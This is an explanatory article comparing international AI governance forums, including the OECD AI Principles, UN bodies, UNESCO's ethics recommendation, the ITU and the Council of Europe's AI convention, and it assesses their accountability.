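# Global forums for AI governance: the AI summits, the United Nations and the OECD compared

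## What the forums are and what they can decide

AI governance covers the laws, standards and institutions through which governments and others try to steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the law is national or, in the European Union (EU), regional. Internationally, governments discuss AI governance in three main kinds of forum: the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of 38 mostly rich countries; several parts of the United Nations (UN); and a series of AI summits that began in 2023 at Bletchley Park in England and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Because the three differ greatly in legal form, "forum" here means any meeting series or standing body in which governments discuss AI and adopt texts.

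None of the three forums has so far adopted a text on AI that legally binds governments or companies. How each forum was set up largely determines what it can adopt and who must then act on it.

### The OECD

Twenty governments founded the OECD by treaty in December 1960. Under the OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960), a Council of all the members may take decisions, which bind the members, or make non-binding recommendations. Both need the agreement of every member, but a government that dislikes a text and does not want to block it can abstain, and the text then applies only to the others. The OECD says the Council works by consensus in practice, which means that it adopts a text without a vote once nobody objects.

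The OECD also has more than 3,500 staff, whom its founding treaty forbids to take instructions from any government, and more than 300 committees and other groups that do the detailed work on standards. Members pay for this mainly through assessed and voluntary contributions under a two-year budget, according to the OECD's financial statements. The OECD therefore has people whose job is to update its texts when they become outdated. For example, ministers adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) in May 2019, and the Council revised it in November 2023 and again in May 2024.

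The OECD Council could have taken a binding decision on AI but chose to issue a recommendation. The OECD describes a recommendation as a political commitment and expects that adherents "will do their best" to carry it out. An adherent is a state, or the EU, that has formally accepted the text, and it need not be an OECD member. Opening the text to non-members matters because OECD membership is narrow. China, India and Brazil are outside it, and joining requires a unanimous invitation from the Council.

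### The United Nations

All 193 UN member states sit in the General Assembly, with one vote each. The Assembly can pass resolutions by majority, though on AI it has generally sought consensus. Its resolutions on subjects like AI are only advice to states. The Security Council can bind members, but its remit is peace and security. The Assembly does have authority within the UN itself, where it can set up bodies, appoint people to them and instruct the Secretary-General.

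The General Assembly used that authority in August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325. The resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), a yearly meeting of governments with companies, academics and civil society. Member states had promised both in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of September 2024. They gave the Global Dialogue no new money from the UN's regular budget, so it relies on voluntary contributions and existing UN offices (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

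In the same New York University policy brief, Camelli and de Mooij concede that the OECD and the G7 can move faster on technical standards. But they argue that rules made by small groups will reflect the interests of the few countries and firms that build AI, and that only the UN can bring every government together with the companies and the people the technology affects. This is a good argument for holding the Dialogue, but it does less to show that the Dialogue can settle anything, since it is designed as a place where governments do not negotiate.

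Two of the UN's specialised agencies, UNESCO (for education, science and culture) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), each have their own treaty, budget and governing body. UNESCO's General Conference and the ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference decide what the agencies do, and the UN General Assembly cannot overrule them. A government may therefore deal with AI through one set of diplomats in New York and others in Paris or Geneva, under different rules.

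### The summits and the leaders' clubs

The summit series has no founding treaty, secretariat, budget or fixed membership. The host government picks the theme, draws up the guest list and leads the drafting of the declaration, a political text without legal force that governments endorse at the meeting. A government that objects can decline to endorse it, as the United States and Britain did in Paris in 2025. The series continues only if a government offers to host the next summit.

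The summits' loose structure allows them to be organised quickly. Britain announced the first one in June 2023 and held it that November, with ministers and the heads of leading AI companies attending. The United Nations, with 193 members and a budget committee, would have struggled to do that. The same looseness makes follow-up harder, because no permanent official has the job of finding out what became of the previous year's promises.

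The G7 and the G20 are older groups of leaders that work alongside these forums. The G7 consists of seven large rich democracies, with the EU attending. The G20 is broader and includes China, India and Brazil, among others, as well as the EU and the African Union. Neither has a treaty or a permanent secretariat, and the presidency passes from country to country each year. They matter for AI governance mostly because they add political weight to the OECD's work and give the OECD more to do. At Osaka in June 2019, G20 leaders welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD recommendation. In 2023 the G7 wrote a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, and the OECD now runs the Hiroshima reporting framework, a questionnaire in which companies describe how they follow the code.

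A task of this kind can continue after leaders lose interest in it. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that an update to the framework came out in May 2026 alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers, but that the G7 leaders' texts at Évian a month later did not mention the process.

### From chair's summary to treaty

Nearly everything these bodies produce on AI is soft law, meaning written norms that states or companies accept without a legal duty to follow them. The table lists the outputs roughly from least to most formal.

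| Output | Who agrees to it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Chair's summary | Only the chair, who writes it | Nobody |
| Declaration | The governments that endorse it | Nobody in law; it is a political promise by those governments |
| Voluntary company commitment | The companies that sign | Nobody in law; a company that breaks it risks its reputation |
| General Assembly resolution | The Assembly, by consensus or by vote | No state, on a subject like AI; it does direct the UN's own officials and bodies |
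| Recommendation | The OECD Council or UNESCO's General Conference | Nobody in law; the OECD expects its adherents to make an effort |
| Treaty | The states that ratify it | Those states, once it is in force |

This is not a ranking by effect. A promise from a company that trains frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) could change more, if the company keeps it, than a resolution that 193 governments adopt but do not act on. The chair's summary is useful too, because nobody has to agree to it and the chair can therefore record disagreements that a consensus text would have to play down.

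When governments decide by consensus, they usually settle on wording that all of them can accept, and the more varied the governments, the vaguer that wording is likely to be. The OECD's 38 members have fairly similar economies and, for the most part, similar politics. In the General Assembly, a consensus text has to be acceptable to both the United States and China.

The advantage of soft law is speed. The expert group that did the preparatory work for the OECD recommendation first met in September 2018, and ministers adopted the recommendation in May 2019 without needing approval from any parliament. When generative AI made the OECD's definition of an AI system look dated, the Council replaced it on its own authority, about three weeks after the responsible committee had approved a draft.

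### A binding text for contrast

The one treaty devoted to AI and human rights comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU and outside all three kinds of forum. The Council of Europe (2024) opened its framework convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention obliges each party to "adopt or maintain" laws or other measures that keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its definition of an AI system matches the OECD's revised one almost word for word, which is one way non-binding standards can become part of binding law.

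Parties must apply the convention to public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf. For the rest of the private sector, each party can either apply the convention's principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first course and Ukraine the second, according to their declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*; the EU intends to rely on its own AI Act. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use. These are large gaps for anyone mainly concerned about military AI or about what happens inside a laboratory before release.

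The convention is also not in force, so it does not yet bind anyone, more than two years after the ceremony in Vilnius. Entry into force requires five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states, and then a wait of a little over three months. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June 2026, among them the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada, but signing does not by itself make a state a party. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but it does not count towards the three because it is not a member state. In late October the Dutch Treaty Database still listed no other ratification.

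### Four tests of accountability

Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can question it and attach consequences. It is a more useful idea than legal force, which is a poor guide to whether anyone has to answer for what they do. It breaks down into four questions that apply to both treaties and press releases.

1. Is there a standard clear enough for an outsider to tell whether someone has met it?
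2. Does someone report against that standard?
3. Can someone else question the report?
4. Does failure have a consequence?

The consequence could be a fine, the loss of a seat or a vote, or a published finding that names a government or a company, though a finding would be a weak consequence.

Assuming it comes into force, the Council of Europe's convention will set only a moderately clear standard. Parties must, for example, ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context, and two honest governments could disagree about what is adequate. The reporting requirement is clearer, since each party must report within two years of joining and at intervals after that.

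The reports go to a Conference of the Parties, which can identify problems, hold public hearings and make specific recommendations on how to apply the convention. Governments can therefore question each other's reports, though each will have its own to defend. Every party must also set up or designate an independent domestic body to oversee compliance, which may prove to be the stricter check.

The convention is weakest on the fourth test. Parties that disagree about its meaning must try to settle the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The convention creates no court and no penalty for a poor report. The Conference may restrict a party's role in its work, but only after that party has had a more general break with the Council of Europe, such as losing membership over serious human-rights violations.

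A binding treaty can therefore pass two of the tests, partly pass another and nearly fail the last. Conversely, the signatories of a text with no legal force can report in detail and face awkward questions in public.

### Main events, 2019 to 2026

| Date | Forum or actor | Event |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | OECD | Ministers adopt the recommendation on AI |
| June 2019 | G20 | Leaders welcome AI principles drawn from it |
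| November 2021 | UNESCO | General Conference adopts a recommendation on the ethics of AI |
| October 2023 | G7 | Code of conduct for developers of advanced AI |
| November 2023 | Summit series | Bletchley Park summit |
| March 2024 | UN | First General Assembly resolution devoted to AI |
| May 2024 | OECD | Council revises the recommendation |
| May 2024 | Summit series | Seoul summit |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe | AI convention opens for signature |
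| September 2024 | UN | Global Digital Compact |
| February 2025 | OECD and G7 | Hiroshima reporting framework opens |
| February 2025 | Summit series | Paris summit |
| July 2025 | China | Proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization |
| August 2025 | UN | Resolution 79/325 creates the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue |
| December 2025 | United States | Launch of Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains |
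| February 2026 | UN | Appointment of the Scientific Panel's 40 members |
| February 2026 | Summit series | New Delhi summit |
| May 2026 | EU | First ratification of the Council of Europe convention |
| June 2026 | G7 | Évian summit, with AI executives at a leaders' lunch |
| July 2026 | UN | First Global Dialogue, in Geneva, and first report of the Scientific Panel |
| July 2026 | China | 29 countries sign the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization |
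| October 2026 | Council of Europe | Convention still has a single ratification |

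## The OECD AI Principles and the body that maintains them

The OECD's Recommendation on AI was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It contains five principles for the people and organisations that build or run AI, and five recommendations to governments. Together, the ten are usually called the OECD AI Principles.

### How the text came about

AI reached the OECD's agenda in 2016. *AI at the OECD* (Wyckoff, 2019), written by an OECD official, traces the work to a meeting of G7 technology ministers in Japan that April. Two years of conferences and studies followed. In May 2018 the OECD's committee on digital policy, to which governments send delegates, agreed to form an informal expert group to work out what a set of principles might contain. The group had more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities. According to the OECD's list of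 participants, its chair was Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister who also chaired the committee, so he presided over both the experts' draft and the negotiation between governments.

The experts met four times. They first met in Paris on 24 and 25 September 2018, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a notice from TUAC, the body that represents trade unions at the OECD. Their last meeting was in February 2019. The committee then turned the experts' paper into a draft recommendation, consulted other parts of the OECD and approved the draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March. Ministers adopted it on 22 May. Governments spent only a few weeks on the text after the experts finished and before the committee approved it, which suggests that the experts had settled most of it.

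The group's membership therefore matters. USCIB, a US business association, reported that experts from Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft "actively shaped" the recommendation. USCIB may have overstated their role, since lobby groups benefit from appearing influential. Trade unions and civil society also had seats in the group. Still, four American companies had a role in the drafting that most of the world's governments lacked.

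Forty-two governments accepted the recommendation at the start, including all 36 that were then OECD members. Agence Europe noted that they included the United States but not China. Some EU states outside the OECD, including Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, were also missing.

### What the principles ask for

The five principles are mainly for "AI actors", a term that covers everyone with an active role in the life of an AI system, including those who deploy or operate it. A hospital that uses an AI diagnostic tool and the firm that built it are both AI actors. The OECD Council amended all five principles in May 2024.

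| Principle | What it asks for | Main additions in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | AI that benefits people and the planet and reduces inequality | An explicit mention of environmental sustainability |
| Rule of law, human rights and democratic values | Respect for these throughout a system's life, with safeguards such as human oversight | Disinformation that AI amplifies; deliberate and accidental misuse |
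| Transparency and explainability | Telling people when they are dealing with AI, helping them understand its output, and letting those it harms challenge that output | Information on what a system can and cannot do |
| Robustness, security and safety | Systems that work properly in normal use, foreseeable misuse and adverse conditions | Ways for people to override, repair or retire a system that risks undue harm |
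| Accountability | Answering for how a system works, according to one's role | Record-keeping and risk management, which used to fall under safety; cooperation with suppliers and users |

The recommendations to governments are more practical. Governments should invest in AI research and open datasets, and help make data, computing power and networks available. They should adapt their regulations, leave room for experiments, and prepare workers for changes in their jobs. Finally, they should cooperate with each other, for example on technical standards and comparable statistics.

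Little in the principles is precise enough for an outsider to check. They are mostly worded with "should", and much of what AI actors should do depends on the context and the state of the art. A company could claim to have met the transparency principle whether it published two pages about its model or two hundred. The vagueness was partly deliberate, since the OECD wanted a standard flexible enough to last.

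### The G20's copy

G20 ministers for trade and the digital economy met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019, less than three weeks after the OECD adopted its AI principles. China and Russia took part, though neither had signed the OECD principles, as The Japan Times (2019) noted before the meeting. The ministers still agreed on a set of G20 AI Principles, which the G20 (2019) described in the ministerial statement as non-binding and "drawn from the OECD Recommendation on AI".

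The G20 AI Principles copied the OECD's almost word for word, with the same ten headings in the same order. This added the support of ministers from China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, none of which had a vote on the OECD's text or had adhered to it. The principles they supported included one that AI actors should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values".

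However, the first sentence of the annex limits what the ministers agreed to. The G20 (2019) "supports" the five principles for AI actors but only "takes note of" the five recommendations to governments. In diplomatic usage, taking note of a text means acknowledging it without endorsing it, so the ministers backed the principles, which are mainly about other people's conduct, but did not endorse the recommendations about their own.

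The G20 principles also left out the OECD's definitions and its instruction to a committee to monitor what governments do. The OECD still did some of that monitoring in *Examples of AI* (2020), a report on national policies that followed up the G20 principles. The G20 annex is a separate document, so the OECD's later revisions do not change it.

### A new definition of an AI system

A full review of the recommendation was due in 2024, but the member countries decided to update the definition of an AI system first. The OECD explained each change in a note on the November 2023 revision.

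| 2019 wording | 2023 wording | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | A system such as ChatGPT acquires some of its objectives in training, without anyone programming them in |
| "makes predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | To show the role of input, which may be data or rules and may come from people or machines |
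| No mention of content | "content" in the list of outputs | To make clear that the definition covers generative AI |
| "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | Virtual environments are real too |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | "levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems go on changing once they are in use, such as a recommender that learns a user's tastes |

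The OECD also argued for updating the definition quickly because the EU, Japan and others were working on their own rules, and a prompt update could encourage them to use the same definition.

The OECD (2024) reported that the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention had both adopted its updated definition of an AI system. In a law, the definition determines what the rules cover, so the AI Act's duties for AI systems do not apply to a product that falls outside it.

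The EU's use of the OECD's description of AI is the best evidence that a non-binding OECD text can have legal effect. The OECD timed its revision with the EU's legislation in mind, so the influence probably ran in both directions. Legislators borrowed only the description. They still had to decide for themselves what companies must do and how to penalize those that fail to do it, and the OECD principles offered little help with penalties.

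The OECD cannot control how others use the definition once it is in their laws. In March 2024 it published an explanatory memorandum on how to read the definition (OECD, 2024), but courts and regulators in each jurisdiction will decide what the words mean there. If the OECD revised the definition again, the AI Act would not change until the EU amended it.

The OECD claims in its overview of the principles that the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the UN all use its definition of an AI system and its account of a system's lifecycle in their legislation, regulatory frameworks or guidance. These range from binding laws to optional guidance. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology used the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems in its AI Risk Management Framework, which American companies do not have to follow.

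### The revision of 2024

The broader revision followed on 3 May 2024, when ministers met in Paris. Generative AI prompted several of the changes, including new passages on disinformation and misuse. Governments also had a growing number of AI policies to reconcile, so the text now asks them to make their rules interoperable, meaning that a company can follow one country's rules without breaking another's.

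Not every change made the text more demanding. Under the 2019 version, AI actors should give people enough information to understand an outcome that affects them. The 2024 version specifies information about the data, factors and logic behind an output, but only "where feasible and useful". The OECD presents the change as a clarification, and it may also reflect how hard it is to explain why a large language model produced a particular answer.

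The timetable for future reports is loose too. In 2019 the Council told its digital policy committee to report within five years and "regularly thereafter". Under the 2024 text the next report is due by May 2029, and later ones at least every ten years. The committee can report sooner, and it approved two interim reports before 2024. But if it did only what the Council requires, the report after next could come as late as 2039, even though the original definition of an AI system lasted less than five years.

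### Who looks after the principles

Several overlapping bodies look after the principles between revisions:

- **The Digital Policy Committee** answers to the Council. It proposes changes to the recommendation and reports on what governments have done about it.
- **The Working Party on AI Governance**, which dates from March 2022, does the detailed work for the committee.
- **The expert community** has more than 500 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. They advise officials but do not take the decisions.
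- **The secretariat** consists of OECD staff, who draft the reports and run the website.

The OECD.AI Policy Observatory website opened in February 2020. Its main resource is a database of national AI policies, which had 1,020 entries from 70 jurisdictions in January 2024 and now draws on more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. Twice a year the OECD invites an official in each jurisdiction to report new policies. For example, a national contact point added the OECD database entry *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 13 May 2026, and an OECD analyst updated it four days later.

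Governments choose what to submit, so a country's number of entries partly reflects its enthusiasm for reporting, and a high count does not necessarily mean that its AI policy is well developed. In February 2026, for example, the head of Saudi Arabia's AI authority announced that the kingdom ranked third in the world for contributions, with more than 60 policies, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global AI partnership* (2026).

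The OECD has also built tools around the principles for companies, including the Hiroshima reporting framework and guidance on due diligence.

### The merger with the Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France founded the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in June 2020 as a separate group of 14 countries and the EU. It was meant to bring governments and experts together on research and pilot projects. Science|Business (2024) traced it to a "hyper-ambitious" attempt by the French president in 2019.

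GPAI had its own members and ministerial council, but its secretariat sat at the OECD under an agreement between Canada, France and the OECD that expired in December 2023. Talks on a new agreement failed that year. In a June 2024 concept note, GPAI (2024) described the two options a group of its members then considered: a secretariat outside the OECD, or a merger with the OECD's own AI work under the GPAI name. They chose the merger, and India, which held the chair, announced it in New Delhi in July 2024. The reasons listed in the note included avoiding duplication and saving money. Members outside the OECD now pay €20,000 a year, down from €54,000, and the OECD's regular budget covers most of the secretariat's costs.

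The merged partnership has three governing bodies. Ministers meet in a Council, usually once a year, to set the partnership's general direction. Officials meet at least twice a year in a Plenary, which approves reports, the work programme and new members. A smaller Steering Group prepares the Plenary's decisions. Business, trade unions and civil society can speak in the Plenary but take no part in its decisions.

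All members of the partnership are equal, whether or not they belong to the OECD, and the Plenary decides by consensus. India can therefore block a GPAI report just as the United States can. But the recommendation belongs to the OECD Council, on which India has no seat.

Joining GPAI and adhering to the recommendation are separate steps, and the lists of countries differ. India, Senegal and Serbia were not on the OECD's list of adherents at the end of 2023, but had accepted the same principles, word for word, in GPAI's terms of reference. Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine had adhered to the recommendation but are not members of GPAI.

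| Group | Size | Countries from outside the OECD |
|---|---|---|
| OECD members | 38 | None |
| Adherents to the recommendation | 47 | Nine, including Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine |
| GPAI members | 46 countries and the EU | Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore |
| G20 when it adopted its AI principles | 19 countries and the EU | Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa |

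The recommendation had 47 adherents in January 2026. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists them as 38 members and nine partners. Saudi Arabia joined GPAI in February 2026, and new members must adhere to the recommendation, so the total may now be 48.

### Have governments changed policy because of the principles?

The OECD's 2024 report on implementation provides the fullest evidence and is favourable. By January 2024, 41 adherents had a national AI strategy, compared with only a few countries in 2017. But governments had many other reasons to write AI strategies as the technology spread, and the OECD's database also held policies from about two dozen jurisdictions that had not adhered to the recommendation.

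The evidence is better when a government names the principles as a source. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that their national strategies drew on them. Denmark and Ireland put them into guidelines for the public sector, and Mexico used them in recommendations on handling personal data. Officials in these countries probably read the principles and found them useful. It is much harder to know what they would have written without them, especially since the information comes from governments reporting to an organisation whose principles they had promised to follow.

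The OECD also sent a questionnaire to delegates in December 2023. Most of the governments that answered reported benefits from adhering to the principles, such as guidance for their own policies and closer alignment with other countries. However, some found the principles too general to turn into practical measures, and several thought the risks of AI also required regulation. One wanted more work on whether the principles were effective, particularly against the risks of frontier AI. Only 17 of the 46 adherents answered a question about the opportunities of generative AI, and only seven answered one about its risks.

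Some adherents asked for better monitoring, including benchmarks, so in February 2026 the OECD (2026) introduced an index that combines 28 indicators to compare countries' progress. It covers the five recommendations to governments, such as investment in research, but not the five principles for AI actors. A country could therefore do well on the index while its companies ignored the principles on transparency and safety. The index also compares only OECD members so far, not the other adherents.

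Governments face no formal consequence for a low score or for ignoring the recommendation altogether, though they might feel embarrassed in front of other governments.

### Rich countries' rules?

Critics often object that rich countries write standards of this kind and other countries have to accept them. The way the principles were made gives this objection some support. Most of the governments that approved the text were rich, and the G20 copied it less than three weeks later, which left countries such as India and South Africa little time to propose anything different. A country that adheres today accepts a text that the OECD's members have already agreed.

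The OECD responds that countries outside its membership can take part. Some non-members have adhered to the AI Principles since 2019, and the merger gave countries such as Brazil, India and Senegal an equal say in GPAI's work. When it announced the merger, the OECD (2024) said it hoped to attract developing and emerging economies. At a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026, GPAI (2026) discussed an AI Policy Toolkit that it is developing with countries outside the partnership.

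GPAI's open membership has attracted few poorer countries so far. The two countries that have joined since the merger, Malta and Saudi Arabia, are both rich, and Senegal is still the only African member. The fee is probably not the main obstacle. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, applicants must also show that they actively promote responsible AI grounded in human rights and that they can nominate qualified experts, and every existing member must agree to admit them. These are reasonable conditions for a working partnership, but a government with few AI specialists will find them harder to meet.

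The objection is weaker for binding law. The clearest cases of legislators adopting the OECD's wording are European, and most European countries helped write it. Poorer countries are more likely to encounter the principles through the G20's copy or as a model when drafting their own policies, and in both cases they can depart from the text. But those outside the OECD cannot vote on the next revision.

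## The UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics and the ITU's work

The UN system's nearest counterpart to the OECD AI Principles is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021). It is not binding either, but many more governments adopted it and it is more detailed. The ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, has no comparable set of principles. It develops technical standards, holds a large yearly conference called AI for Good and, since July 2026, has hosted a commission whose members include chief executives and heads of state.

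### How UNESCO wrote its recommendation

UNESCO's General Conference, which includes all its members, commissioned the recommendation in November 2019. The Director-General set up an expert group the following March. The experts worked online because of the pandemic and had a first version by early May, according to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They consulted outside groups and finished a fuller draft that September.

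Experts nominated by governments then negotiated the text over two weeks in April and June 2021. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) counted about 300 participants from 102 member states. That was just over half the membership, and far more than the 42 governments that first accepted the OECD principles. UNESCO's members also included China, India and Russia.

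UNESCO reports that its General Conference adopted the recommendation by acclamation in November 2021, so there was no recorded vote. UNESCO and the UN each had 193 members at the time, but their memberships differed. Palestine belonged to UNESCO but not to the UN, and the United States had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and followed the negotiations only as an observer.

### Where it goes further than the OECD

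The recommendation has 11 policy areas, including health, education, culture and the labour market. On several subjects, it asks governments for things that the 2019 OECD text did not mention or covered only briefly.

| Subject | OECD, 2019 | UNESCO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Not mentioned | AI systems "should not be used" for either |
| Environment | AI should help protect natural environments | Governments should assess AI's energy use, carbon footprint and demand for raw materials |
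| Gender | AI should help reduce gender inequality | A policy area of its own, with dedicated public money |
| Personal data | AI actors should respect privacy | People should be able to see and even erase records of their data |
| Legal status of AI | Not mentioned | No legal personality for AI systems |

Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or personal traits and treating them better or worse as a result. UNESCO's press release, which Beijing Normal University reposted, described the passage on scoring and surveillance as an explicit ban. "Ban" is too strong, because the text is non-binding and the passage says "should". The recommendation also does not define either term, so a government with cameras on every street can argue that its surveillance is targeted and lawful. The South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* noted that Gabriela Ramos,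 the UNESCO official who led the work, named no country or company that practised either when she presented the passage. This vagueness probably helped the text to pass without objection.

Campaigners could still use the wording. AlgorithmWatch's *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021) praised the passages on mass surveillance, saving resources and the rights of people whom AI systems affect. The group, which campaigns on automated decision-making, said such language was sorely missing from the EU's draft AI Act. The final Act does prohibit some kinds of social scoring, and companies that break this rule risk large fines.

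### Reports and assessments

UNESCO's constitution requires each member state to submit a new recommendation to its competent authorities within a year. Members must also report to UNESCO on what they have done about it, at times the General Conference sets. Governments therefore have a legal duty to report on the AI recommendation, though they don't have to follow it. When the text passed, Audrey Azoulay, then Director-General, said UNESCO would ask all 193 members to report regularly, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. UNESCO staff combine the members' reports into one for the organisation's governing bodies.

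Members also asked UNESCO for practical help, and in December 2022 UNESCO launched two tools at a forum in Prague.

The Readiness Assessment Methodology is a long questionnaire about a country's laws, institutions, skills, research, economy and technical infrastructure. Each assessment leads to a published report with recommendations. Chile was the first country to finish. UNESCO hired a Chilean consulting firm, which worked with the government and completed the assessment in less than a year, according to the Chilean website Índice Latam.

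The number of countries that have started an assessment is easier to find than the number that have finished one. Índice Latam put the number using the method at about 50, when reports from Uruguay, the Dominican Republic and Cuba were still to come. More reports have appeared since. UNESCO and India's technology ministry released India's at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment* (2026), and El Salvador has also presented one. Kazakhstan began its assessment only in May 2026, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO's AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026). Even if all 50 had finished, they would make up about a quarter of UNESCO's membership.

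The second tool, the Ethical Impact Assessment, covers one AI system at a time and is mainly for public bodies about to buy or build one. Officials first describe what the system is for, whom it will affect and whether they need AI for the task at all. They then work through the recommendation's principles, noting possible harms and how they would prevent them. An agency that did this honestly could decide not to buy the system, but UNESCO cannot make an agency use the tool.

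### Does anyone have to answer for ignoring it?

The recommendation does slightly better than the OECD principles on the first of the four accountability tests, a clear standard. An outsider could often tell whether a government is violating its provision against social scoring, even without an agreed definition of the term. Most of the other provisions are about as general as the OECD's.

UNESCO does best on reporting, because its members, unlike the OECD's adherents, have a legal duty to report. However, governments write the reports about themselves, and UNESCO has no body that questions them about their answers. The readiness assessments bring in outsiders, but they are voluntary, and UNESCO produces them with the government being assessed. This collaboration makes officials more likely to read the findings, but it also makes UNESCO less likely to be harsh. The assessment of El Salvador,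 for example, found strong legal structures and a leading position in the region, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*.

A UNESCO member faces no penalty for ignoring a recommendation or failing to report on one, though it can lose its vote in the General Conference for not paying its contributions.

### The United States leaves again

The United States rejoined UNESCO in July 2023, partly to curb Chinese influence there, according to Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025). Two years later the Trump administration announced that the country would leave again. It cited UNESCO's "divisive social and cultural causes", its focus on the UN's development goals and its admission of Palestine, none of which concerned AI. South Asian Herald's *United States to Withdraw from UNESCO by End of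 2026* explains that the withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026 and that the country remains a full member until then.

The United States therefore had no vote on the recommendation in 2021 and will have no duty to report on it from January 2027. Many of the companies that build frontier AI are American, so this is a serious gap in a text that UNESCO presents as global. The OECD principles do not have this gap, because the United States helped write them and has accepted them.

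### The ITU's technical standards

The ITU was founded in 1865 and has 194 member states. More than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations also belong to it, according to the ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). The ITU is best known for allocating radio frequencies and satellite orbits under binding treaty rules. Its technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

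The ITU's new work on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, shows how a standard begins. In July 2026 the ITU announced a focus group on how to establish an agent's digital identity and keep its behaviour trustworthy. Any interested expert can join. The group planned its first meeting for Paris in November 2026 and its second for Geneva in January 2027. It will pass its results to Study Group 17, the ITU committee for security standards, which can develop them into a formal standard, though this will take time and agents are changing quickly.

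Other ITU experts are working on benchmarks for AI models. Tanner and colleagues report that the discussion at a July 2026 workshop on testing built on the work of another ITU study group. At the same summit, a Chinese state research institute invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating models. The ITU also works with ISO and IEC, two standards bodies outside the UN, and the three planned a joint AI standards summit in South Korea for December 2025, according to the ITU (2025).

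A technical standard can pass the first accountability test more easily than a statement of ethics, because engineers can check a product against it. But the ITU does not punish companies that choose a different standard or none.

### AI for Good

The AI for Good Global Summit, which began in 2017, is separate from the summit series that started at Bletchley Park. The ITU organises it in Geneva with more than 50 other UN bodies and the Swiss government. It is part policy conference and part trade fair, with a robotics competition for young people and a film festival. The ITU counted more than 12,000 people from 177 countries at the 2026 summit and a UN forum on digital development held the same week.

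Governments do not negotiate a declaration at the summit. In 2025 ministers took part in a one-day "AI Governance Dialogue" there, and its two chairs, one from the United Arab Emirates and one from France, wrote up the result in a statement that no government had to sign. The ten points in Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025), *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*, include the advice, which few governments would dispute, that "governance that affects all should be shaped by all".

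### A commission of executives and presidents

The ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission on 2 July 2026, and the commission first met six days later. Its co-chairs are Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce. The ITU's Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is vice-chair.

ITEdgeNews' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good* lists 44 members. Twenty-seven come from companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE, and one represents the mobile phone industry's trade association. Only eight represent national governments, including the presidents of Rwanda, Estonia and Iceland, and none represents the government of the United States or China. Six come from international organisations and two from non-profit groups.

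Commissioners will meet once a year and issue "calls to action" on three subjects: trust in AI, access to it and its use against global problems. On trust, they will examine "the appropriate level and sources of intervention" needed for responsible AI, according to the AI for Good Global Commission's *About Us*. Most of the commissioners are business leaders, whose experience is useful for that question but who also have an obvious interest in how much intervention their businesses face.

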